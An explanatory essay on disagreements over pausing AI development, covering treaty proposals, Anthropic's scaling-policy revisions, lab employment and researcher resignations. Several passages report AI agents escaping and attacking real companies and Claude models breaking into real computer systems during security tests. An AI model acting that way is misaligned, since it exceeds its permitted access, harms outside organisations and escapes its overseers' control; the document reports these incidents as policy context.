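Other people want to stop even though they think a catastrophe is unlikely. James Koppel, who signed the 2023 pause letter, considered a 1 per cent chance of extinction too high. Dalrymple's lower figure of 5 per cent amounts to 400 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Extinction is permanent, whereas waiting only postpones the benefits of an aligned superintelligence, provided researchers can still build one later.

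That calculation leaves out what might go wrong during the wait. Someone who gives AI a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world might want only a short, carefully timed pause if they think civilisation will probably collapse within a century without AI. If they had more faith in a world without advanced AI, they could reasonably want to wait for decades.

An OpenAI employee was more optimistic still, and thought the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering people in the next few decades was tiny, partly because they expected dangerous systems to take a long time to arrive. They opposed a pause on AI because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, but said they would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. In their view, such a ban would presumably sacrifice little if nobody was close to building it.

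A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who rejected a ban in 2025 said they did not think alignment was so hard that every current approach was doomed, and they did not think a ban was remotely achievable politically. Evidence that alignment was harder than they thought might have changed their mind about the first point, but they would still have had the political objection.

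## Do they disagree about whether AI development can be slowed?

That political objection is common even among people who would like AI development to stop. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in 2023 that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. He estimated a 10 to 90 per cent risk that misaligned AI would end up running the world if companies built very advanced AI soon. But he was unsure whether the kind of pause governments might actually adopt would help. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

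Shortly before that, a forum for effective altruists held a debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander, who summarised it, wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous. But the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause, even though many participants had signed FLI's letter asking for one. Some wanted to stop just before AI became dangerous, some wanted to wait until governments had set up a regulator, some wanted to stop altogether, and some did not want to stop at all. They also disagreed about whether a pause could work and what would happen if it only partly worked.

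### If rivals carry on

The most familiar objection to a pause is that if the United States pauses and China doesn't, China will catch up and nobody will be safer. Less careful companies could also catch up with more careful ones, which are the most likely to obey a pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that pausing is not possible, because America's adversaries would keep going and investors with trillions of dollars oppose even slight restrictions.

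Most campaigners accept much of this. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that another country might catch up a couple of years into an agreement between America and China that nobody enforced elsewhere. This is why they want a global treaty, and why "China would continue" is a weaker objection to their proposal than to a unilateral pause. The main disagreement is about whether governments would sign and keep such a treaty.

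In 2023, supporters of a pause pointed out that people have held back valuable technologies before. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. A sceptic replied that in such cases officials had real evidence of harm, while nobody had any data on the danger from superintelligence. He also thought countries would be far more tempted to cheat, because one that had such AI to itself could threaten all the others.

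Leaders' temptation to cheat on a treaty depends on what they believe about alignment. A president who expects the first country with superintelligence to control it has a strong reason to cheat. If the president expects nobody to control it, cheating is suicidal, and stopping makes sense even without trusting the other side. Scher and colleagues are counting on leaders to conclude that nobody would control it. Someone who is optimistic about alignment should therefore be more pessimistic about a treaty, which makes it hard to separate the technical disagreement from the political one.

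The sceptic's point about data has weakened since 2023. OpenAI's agents have escaped and attacked real companies, and world leaders have called for pacing at the United Nations. Alexander, who favoured short, carefully timed pauses in 2023, now prefers a global one lasting decades. Even Anthropic has moved towards slowing development. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company urged the US government to introduce pauses in training, and Mowshowitz lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself among Amodei's proposals for legislation. These developments suggest that American politics could change, but they are much weaker evidence that China would accept inspections.

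### If progress catches up afterwards

Another worry is that progress delayed by a pause might arrive all at once when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power available for developers' largest training run quadruples each year. Without a pause, they would train a series of gradually stronger models, and alignment researchers could study each one. If governments banned larger runs for two years and then lifted the ban, developers could jump straight to a run sixteen times larger. Researchers would then face two years of new problems at once.

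Sixteen is probably too high, because part of the growth comes from companies buying more chips, and they would buy fewer if they could not use them for training. Governments could also raise the limit in steps. Karnofsky's ideal pause would have let developers advance a little once it was clear how to do so with negligible risk of catastrophe, then required them to stop again. He also wanted to stop companies from building more of the most useful hardware and inventing better algorithms, so that less progress would accumulate during the pause.

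Karnofsky worried about a "partial pause" without these features. Governments might ban large training runs but leave algorithms alone, or write rules with so many loopholes that compliance was effectively voluntary. People worried about AI would then leave the field to people who weren't. He was still inclined to welcome an American law that capped training runs at the existing level until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risk, even if other countries had not yet joined, because it would show the world that America was serious. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and officials enforced it inconsistently. He had little confidence in either judgement.

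Karnofsky could reasonably have answered "yes", "no" or "it depends" if asked whether he supported a pause in America. Closing loopholes in a pause also makes it harder to pass. Another participant in the discussion expected a hardware pause of more than ten years to effectively dismantle the chip company Nvidia, and he thought many people who told pollsters they liked the idea of a pause would not support that.

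### If nothing bad happens

If governments stop AI development and no disaster follows, it may be unclear whether the pause prevented one or there was never any danger. Karnofsky feared that people would decide the advocates had "cried wolf", and that development would then resume faster than before.

The 2023 pause letter damaged its signatories' credibility when no pause followed. Companies went on to train models well beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and critics still mock the signatories.

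An anonymous researcher at a major AI company proposed a conditional pause, triggered by standard tests, as a better option. Developers might, for example, have to stop once a model could complete 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with 80 per cent reliability. The researcher argued that by then there would be evidence to show the public and better models to study. More people would support the rule, since nearly everyone agrees that companies shouldn't build a very dangerous system, and it would not require anyone to give up what they were already doing.

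A campaigner who had written about pausing with PauseAI's founder replied that this was mostly a choice about timing, since somebody would eventually have to stop either way. He compared a conditional pause to walking towards a cliff in thick mist and planning to halt at the last moment. He argued that nobody knew which test results would mean danger was near, and that companies, governments and the public could take years to agree to stop, so he wanted to start building that agreement early.

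### What happened to the companies' conditional pauses

Anthropic had just begun to try something similar. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky liked such policies because people who disagreed about the danger could support them, but he said they were no substitute for regulation. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

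Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since. These are the changes that matter most for when it would have to stop, as recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but replaces tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the danger level |
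| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires its third safety level to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to stop regardless of what competitors do |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States more clearly that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Specifies that steady overall progress does not count as "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, even if AI is responsible for much of it |

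Anthropic gave reasons for the earlier changes, arguing for example that the third safety level was mainly about large numbers of people misusing a model, so a few dishonest employees would not add much to the risk. Even if each change is sensible, together they can leave outsiders with less to hold the company to.

The February 2026 rewrite differed in that it gave up the central promise. Anthropic argued mainly that risk depends on all developers. It said that if one company paused while competitors with weaker protections carried on, those competitors would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

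Anthropic also found its danger thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty made its case weak. A single company also seemed unable to reach the highest levels of security.

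The campaigner was therefore right to doubt that clear evidence would arrive in time and bring people together. This undermines the main attraction of waiting, but it does not prove that an immediate pause would have been better. The agents' escape probably did more to change minds than any planned test.

The current policy still contains two promises to delay development of a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, but only for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to. This is the situation people usually mean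 when they talk about a race, and the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by stopping.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them now consider company safety commitments worthless. A critic in the discussion of Karnofsky's post on the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

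Anthropic could reply that openly withdrawing a promise is better than keeping it but defining the later safety levels so loosely that compliance is easy. It says it considered using such loose definitions and decided against it. But people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it in public, because of the original promise.

Pause advocates and Anthropic now agree that a company can't be expected to stop alone. Advocates take this as proof that voluntary promises don't work and that governments must require everyone to stop. Anthropic also wants governments to act, but it intends to keep building until they do.

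Anthropic can still slow down by choice. In November 2026, Johnson reports, it delayed its next model by six weeks to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and said the delay could be longer. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). A short delay evidently need not frighten investors, though a halt in training might.

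### What one draft treaty would require

Campaigners have been drafting international agreements to restrict AI development for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues sets out, article by article, what a halt lasting perhaps decades would involve.

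The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. This is a tenth of the limit PauseAI proposed in 2024, and slightly less than developers were using for nearly state-of-the-art models in August 2025. People could keep using existing models, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. For new runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. Smaller runs would need no permission.

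The draft would give governments 120 days to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to move these clusters into monitored facilities. The draft can leave hobbyists alone because even the largest unmonitored cluster would take about a week to do 10^22 operations, and roughly two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

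The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that improves AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it is necessary. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 243 times as many today, and the limit on training would be almost useless. To check compliance, governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, which makes monitoring them more feasible than it sounds.

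A country suspected of violating the agreement would have five days to explain itself. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could then order more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly, avoid harming civilians where practical, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

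These rules look much stronger against small countries than against America and China, the two that matter most. Under the draft, the council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. Each would have to rely on its own spies to monitor the other, which the treaty encourages. The threat of an air strike is also hard to believe between two nuclear powers. The treaty would probably last only while both still thought superintelligence was too dangerous to build.

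Critics in the 2023 debate feared that a long pause would require a global police state, because as computers and algorithms improved, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including laptops. The research ban is meant to prevent this by keeping dangerous training confined to large data centres, but it requires watching researchers instead, which some people will find just as objectionable. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Alexander thought in 2023 that fears of a world dictatorship were silly, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, though an AI treaty could fail for the same reasons.

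Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposal does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has proposed a milder plan. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance. The group is recommending this scenario rather than predicting it, but thinks it plausible enough to aim for. Many people who want a pause would not consider this one, because life would still change very quickly. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

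A stricter version of the plan would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. One online commenter thought this might be as good or better, but noted that it could increase the reward for cheating. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage if AI was still advancing in the open, but it might gain a great deal if everyone else had given up their chips.

### Why a pessimist may still prefer technical work

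People who would welcome a treaty still have to decide whether to campaign for one. A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why they might not. Let s be the chance of a slowdown, b the chance of a good outcome with a slowdown, and a the chance of a good outcome without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then:

P = s·b + (1 − s)·a

A pessimist might put the probability of a slowdown (s) at 0.1, the probability of a good outcome with a slowdown (b) at 0.7, and the probability of a good outcome without one (a) at 0.1. The overall probability of a good outcome (P) is then 0.16. If campaigning raises s by one percentage point, P rises by b − a, or 0.6 points. If alignment research raises a by one point, P rises by 1 − s, or 0.9 points. Although this person thinks a slowdown would make a good outcome seven times as likely, a one-point increase in a raises P more than the same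 increase in s, because they think a slowdown is unlikely.

But raising s by a point may take less effort than raising a by a point. For the pessimist, campaigning is the better choice if the same effort would raise s by more than 1.5 points for every point it would add to a. This could easily be true, especially for people better at politics than mathematics. It could also be false for an experienced alignment researcher who has never spoken to a politician, so even a pessimist may choose technical work.

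An optimist might think b = 0.8 and a = 0.7. One point of s now adds only 0.1 points to P, while one point of a still adds 0.9, so campaigning would have to move s nine times as far as research moves a to be worth the same effort. The optimist agrees that a slowdown would help, but has little reason to work on it. Research might also raise b, since people could use its results during a slowdown, and this would make technical work more attractive to both of them.

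So far the example assumes that slowdowns help on average. Now suppose that half of them would backfire, perhaps because careful developers stop and careless ones don't. If the pessimist gives a good outcome a 5 per cent chance after a slowdown that backfires and 70 per cent after one that doesn't, b falls to 0.375. Each percentage point of s then still adds 0.275 points to the chance of a good outcome, less than half as much as before.

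Suppose the optimist puts the chance of a good outcome at 50 per cent after a failed slowdown and 80 per cent after a successful one. Then b is 0.65, which is lower than the 0.7 the optimist expects without any slowdown. Each extra point of s therefore reduces P by 0.05 points, so the optimist should oppose the campaign. With these numbers, the pessimist would want a slowdown if at least about 8 per cent of attempts succeeded, whereas the optimist would want at least two-thirds to succeed.

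## Why does working at an AI company divide them?

Alignment researchers have to choose where to work, and many of the jobs are at frontier AI companies. A researcher may therefore be making AI safer for an employer that a pause campaigner thinks should not be building it at all. The two could agree about the danger and still each think the other is contributing to it.

### The case for working inside

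Researchers inside a company can study models and records that outsiders never see. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's staff searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. They also reran part of one incident with the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5. Giving the model stronger signs that it was on the real internet made little difference, but it mostly stopped when they told it outright. This suggests that the model would respect the limit on attacking real systems but was bad at working out when it applied, which is useful to know when trying to fix the problem.

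Outsiders can sometimes get access too. Anthropic found one of the break-ins while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, though METR depended on Anthropic to provide it. Anthropic first said its models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, and later admitted that this claim was too strong. Insiders had the evidence to correct the original claim, which everyone else had to take on trust.

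Another reason to work at an AI company is to influence it. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that different people make different decisions at a large company. Some build the models and might adopt a safer technique, others look after security or decide which laws to support, and a few senior people will make the most important decisions. An employee can learn which of them are open to persuasion. Nanda thought his job did good through both his research and this kind of influence.

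The last argument is that if everyone who fears superintelligence refuses to work at frontier companies, the people who fear it least will decide how much testing is enough. Nanda also doubted that a mass resignation would take away the companies' excuse. Much of ordinary AI training involves getting a model to do what people want when that is hard to specify, for example making it flatter users less. Most people who do this work don't think much about superintelligence and would not quit, and a company could easily present them to politicians as its alignment team.

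### The case against

Critics respond with accusations of safety-washing. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that job listings from 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser popular with effective altruists, make Anthropic and OpenAI look more careful than they have been. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks alignment research is one of the main excuses for letting the race continue. In his view, politicians would be much more alarmed if all the alignment researchers resigned and said why.

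Alignment researchers give the companies they work for more than a good reputation. A model that flatters users less and cheats less on its tasks is a better product, so some safety work probably helps a company compete. Well-known researchers may also attract talented colleagues who would not otherwise have joined.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is most worried about how working at an AI company affects people's judgement. In a discussion with other effective altruists, she wrote that those who hope to change the industry from within "are quickly captured and then rationalize together". She thought most of their reasons for rejecting a pause came down to their "reputation with and access to industry", and that technical safety appealed to them because they had trained for it and it had the most status. Some campaigners have protested outside the companies, including with hunger strikes.

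The person she was answering offered the simpler explanation that people may just disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how the public would react to a pause movement, and how much useful work they can do inside a company. These are hard questions, so it would be surprising if everyone agreed. Elmore thought the disagreement went much deeper, and that effective altruists had stopped noticing their own assumptions. Her theory may well be true of some people, but this self-deception is hard to test for.

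### Staying, but speaking out

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński proposed a compromise for people who join frontier companies to reduce the risk of extinction but would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. They argue that such people may stay if they state this preference publicly, with their safety work as a fallback in case governments never agree on a ban.

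The proposal is meant to solve a coordination problem. Politicians are less likely to suggest stopping the race if they expect experts to object, and experts are less likely to support stopping if they expect to be alone. Ishual and Bagiński compare this to the nuclear arms race. The United States did not disarm on its own and was willing to build more warheads, but Americans also made clear they would support a joint reduction.

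They don't think this is disloyal. An employee who asks only their own company to accept a costly safeguard puts it at a disadvantage, whereas a ban would bind its rivals too. Buteau says that friends at AI companies have accepted this logic but still feared losing face with colleagues, or even losing their jobs. He told them he felt betrayed because he accepted their decision to work there, yet they would not say one sentence in support of what he was trying to do.

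Ishual and Bagiński also ask influential employees to get their company to promise not to punish anyone for speaking out, and to say publicly if it refuses. They want others in the community to praise employees who join and speak out, and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who join and keep quiet.

One reader considered this last request a threat. The reply was that nobody is owed another person's respect, so withholding it isn't a punishment. Another reader expected that once speaking out became normal, people would feel pressure to say things more extreme than they believed. This seems the more serious problem. If silent employees lose their friends' respect, some will endorse a ban just to keep it, and politicians will learn less from employees' statements, which would defeat the purpose of speaking out.

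### How company researchers replied

Several employees answered publicly. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate not to. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium despite working to make models more capable was about 70 per cent sure that it would be an improvement, but much less sure if it left out hardware and algorithms. This employee regularly said such things at work with few social consequences, but expected it to be harder at other companies.

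Others openly disagreed with a ban. One respondent opposed any ban or pause but defended Gao's freedom to speak. An OpenAI employee would support only a ban on dangerous superintelligence. A researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter now thought it premature and preferred a conditional pause later, when there would be more evidence of misalignment and AI could help with the research.

Nanda disagreed that the experts' silence was what stood in the way of a ban, because he did not think a ban was politically achievable. Geoffrey Hinton was already calling the race dangerous, and Nanda doubted that a few more names would matter. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees had been willing to call for a shutdown. Even Gao's statement seemed to him much weaker than what Ishual and Bagiński wanted, since both people who expect researchers to solve alignment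 in time and people who oppose any government ban could agree with it. He knew that Gao's own views were stronger.

Soares replied that such statements could help even if a ban was unlikely. He had heard from several elected officials who noticed that company staff talk about risk but never ask anyone to stop them. He thought that if even 12 respected people at one company said they wanted everyone, including themselves, to stop, their colleagues would find it easier to say the same.

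Nanda said that large companies generally let employees speak to journalists only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. He thought someone who kept calling for a halt in interviews would probably lose permission to give them, and might lose their job if they carried on anyway. He was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He considered this normal for a big company, but regretted that his own interviews might mislead people about his views.

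Soares thought that a researcher who had to accept such a rule could probably do about as much good elsewhere. But he did not tell Nanda to quit. He suggested raising the matter with senior managers and seeing what they decided, because a press office might object only out of habit.

A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher once agreed with Nanda but later came to agree with Soares. At OpenAI they were afraid to say things that might get them fired, even when they hardly cared whether they stayed. Looking back, they often could not identify anything concrete worth fearing, which suggests that loyalty can keep people quiet without anyone ordering them to be.

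### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

A year later, one employee, Jacob Coxon, did resign and say why. He left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27, after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so his work was on building more capable models rather than on alignment.

He announced his departure in a series of posts on X. He wrote that most of OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him calling this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat.

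Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also thought people there were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. Gonzales reports that in an interview with *Wired*, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and he still owned OpenAI shares, which a halt to AI development would presumably make less valuable. It is therefore hard to argue that he spoke out for money.

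Some of his colleagues agreed with him publicly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger backed his account of the danger and that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called it "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at the company, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. He said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

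Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) points out that the two agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei had just proposed pacing, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

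*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded quickly, saying he would soon introduce his bill against superintelligence, though Lichtenberg indicates that he was already working on it. In its statement *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, the consumer group Public Citizen linked Coxon's exit to earlier departures over safety. The news reports by Nolan, Huamani and Lichtenberg quote no pause group, so they don't show whether campaigners tried to recruit Coxon or avoided him.

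Coxon does not seem to have endorsed any campaign that September. Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon suggested no new legislation and mainly addressed other researchers, urging them to "call for different conditions". Coxon told *Wired* that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to AI that improves itself, and that international agreements might follow. This is closer to a first step towards a pause than to PauseAI's demand for one now. Campaigners can fairly quote him as saying that a ban may be necessary, but they can't fairly describe him as a supporter of the movement.

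Over 100 million people saw his posts within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg thinks this may have been because the public was already angry about data centres. He also warns that hearing a claim repeatedly can make people more likely to believe it, even if it is false.

Other resignations are even easier to misread. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026, warning in a letter that the world was in peril. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he attributed the peril to several connected crises, not only AI, and wanted to write and study poetry. The report mentions no call for a pause.

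### Who pays for each side

Frontier companies pay their own safety teams. Outside the companies, the largest funder of alignment research is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one funding round. Governments have also begun to fund some of this work, as Canada and Germany have with Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

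Campaign groups have very unequal funding. FLI received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and can afford to lobby, advertise and give grants. David Krueger's group Evitable, by contrast, was still far short of its crowdfunding target a month before the appeal closed. Small campaigns do seem to struggle for money, but it isn't quite right to describe alignment research as rich and campaigning as poor.

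Both sides have funders with ties to AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. One critic says his philanthropy is reluctant to fund anyone who tries to stop the companies, and points to its staff's connections with people at Anthropic. But Jaan Tallinn, who led that round, co-founded FLI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to FLI, and Elon Musk now runs a frontier AI company.

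Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic but funded different causes, so owning part of the company doesn't seem to decide what a funder will support. The rules against political funding that Elmore has pointed out could also keep a funder from supporting PauseAI US, whatever its investments. Those rules would not explain a refusal to fund research on how a pause might work, so a funder's decisions about that research would be better evidence of its views.

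### Do jobs predict positions better than beliefs do?

People's beliefs about alignment and politics explain their views on a ban better than their employers do. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic employed someone who wanted a moratorium lasting decades, someone who resigned over the race, and a chief executive who rejected a halt. Nanda thought that alignment was not hopeless and that a ban was unachievable, so he opposed campaigning for one. Soares was more pessimistic about alignment and more hopeful about politicians, and he wanted everyone to stop.

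Working at an AI company can change people's beliefs, but people can also take the job because of beliefs they already hold. Matthew Barnett is a clear example of the latter. He worked at Epoch, a research group that had received safety funding, before co-founding Mechanize, an AI startup. By his account, Elmore called him a "sellout and traitor" for it. Barnett denied misusing any charitable money and said that the startup had its own funding. He had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so that opinion cannot have come from the startup.

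Coxon's beliefs are harder to separate from his jobs. He moved to Anthropic partly because he thought it took safety more seriously, then concluded within months that no company could be trusted to build AI that outperforms people at most things. Seeing Anthropic from the inside seems to have made him more worried, the opposite of what Elmore's theory predicts. But he stayed only four months, and she could reply that the people who resist capture are the ones who leave.

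Employers may have more influence over what people say. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all confirmed Coxon's warning and kept their jobs, so Anthropic's staff could evidently tell the public that AI might kill everyone. But none of the three asked for a ban in the statements that Nolan and Lichtenberg quote. Similarly, chief executives endorsed the 2023 warning about extinction but did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition. These people may sincerely think a ban would fail, as Nanda does. But if beliefs alone explained the difference, some researchers who want a ban would probably still say so while employed, as Gao and his Anthropic counterpart nearly did, and the rest would have no reason for the fear that Buteau's friends felt.

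Nobody knows how many people are in their position. The employees who answered Ishual and Bagiński did so on a public forum, where those most afraid of their employer were the least likely to write. No one has compared a large group of researchers who agree about alignment and politics but work for different kinds of employer. The few available cases show that a salary from an AI company doesn't settle what someone believes, but they can't show how much of employees' silence it explains.

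## Why do many researchers who favour slowing down keep away from PauseAI?

Researchers outside the frontier companies don't risk offending their employer by calling for a pause, but many who want AI development slowed still keep away from PauseAI. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, a computer science student on the forum LessWrong asked why. The student wrote that Yudkowsky and FLI both seemed to want a pause, but neither was telling people to support PauseAI, and hardly anyone treated this as a problem.

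Some respondents disagreed with PauseAI's demands, and others doubted its accuracy, feared for their credibility with governments, or disliked activism. They were a small group who chose to answer, so their replies don't show how common each reason is.

### Objections to the demands

According to one reply, many people in AI safety want governments to slow AI progress but don't want relatively responsible companies to stop on their own. The commenter thought PauseAI wanted those companies to do so. But in mid-2026 the international PauseAI described its demand as a binding international treaty and agreed that a unilateral pause was not a long-term solution. PauseAI US also campaigns for a treaty. The misunderstanding is easy to explain, because protesters calling for a pause outside Google DeepMind sound as if they want DeepMind to pause first.

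Protesters can ask for something more careful, but it makes a worse slogan. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the example of asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too. The article expresses doubt that such hedged demands can rally many people.

Other commenters objected to the rules PauseAI would impose. One thought the rules would cover models that even many pessimists consider almost free of risk, and that a milder proposal might actually pass. A defender answered that the website was probably out of date, and that they did not mind pausing too early.

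Another commenter feared that a pause would apply only to private companies, so that within about three years the most advanced AI would be military, developed in secret and hard to control by treaty. Someone else would have been "overjoyed" to see AI research go underground, because small groups that cannot share their results would progress much more slowly than thousands of researchers working in the open. Both might want AI slowed, but they could not easily support the same law.

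### Doubts about accuracy and tone

Some readers thought PauseAI's web page on the risks of AI exaggerated them, or listed every bad thing its volunteers could find. Researchers who are used to qualifying their claims may not want to be associated with a page like that, even if they agree with most of it.

Others disliked the protests. One effective altruist, who was unsure whether a pause was a good idea, called them juvenile and said that protesters had called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When asked for evidence, the critic admitted possibly misremembering, having found a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis were "reckless". Someone else thought "reckless" was mild for a protest. Some AI company employees describe the race in similar terms.

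The complaints about PauseAI US are more personal. In 2026 an AI policy advocate said Holly Elmore, who runs the group, had repeatedly attacked them online for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. The advocate refused to donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to the international PauseAI while the two groups shared a name. A member of Elmore's staff replied that she tells people it is morally wrong to join AI companies and that he agrees. He said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts, liked many of them, and thought she was probably doing more good than harm.

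One of the clearest differences between PauseAI and the American group is over attacks on people's character, which PauseAI gave as its reason for withdrawing its endorsement of the American group's leadership. But because the two groups share a name, a researcher offended by one may avoid both, and disclaimers do little to prevent this.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* makes the more general complaint that activism tends to encourage hostility because stories about enemies attract attention. Its public example is a post by Yudkowsky, but many of its other observations come from private conversations, so outsiders cannot check how well this criticism applies to either PauseAI group.

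### Fear for credibility, and dislike of activism

Several people who replied to the student thought that AI safety had little political capital and should not use it on a pause that would not happen. One wanted to influence governments and companies now and feared making demands that "get you thrown out of the room". Another preferred to persuade companies to adopt safeguards against misaligned models, which needs much less political support.

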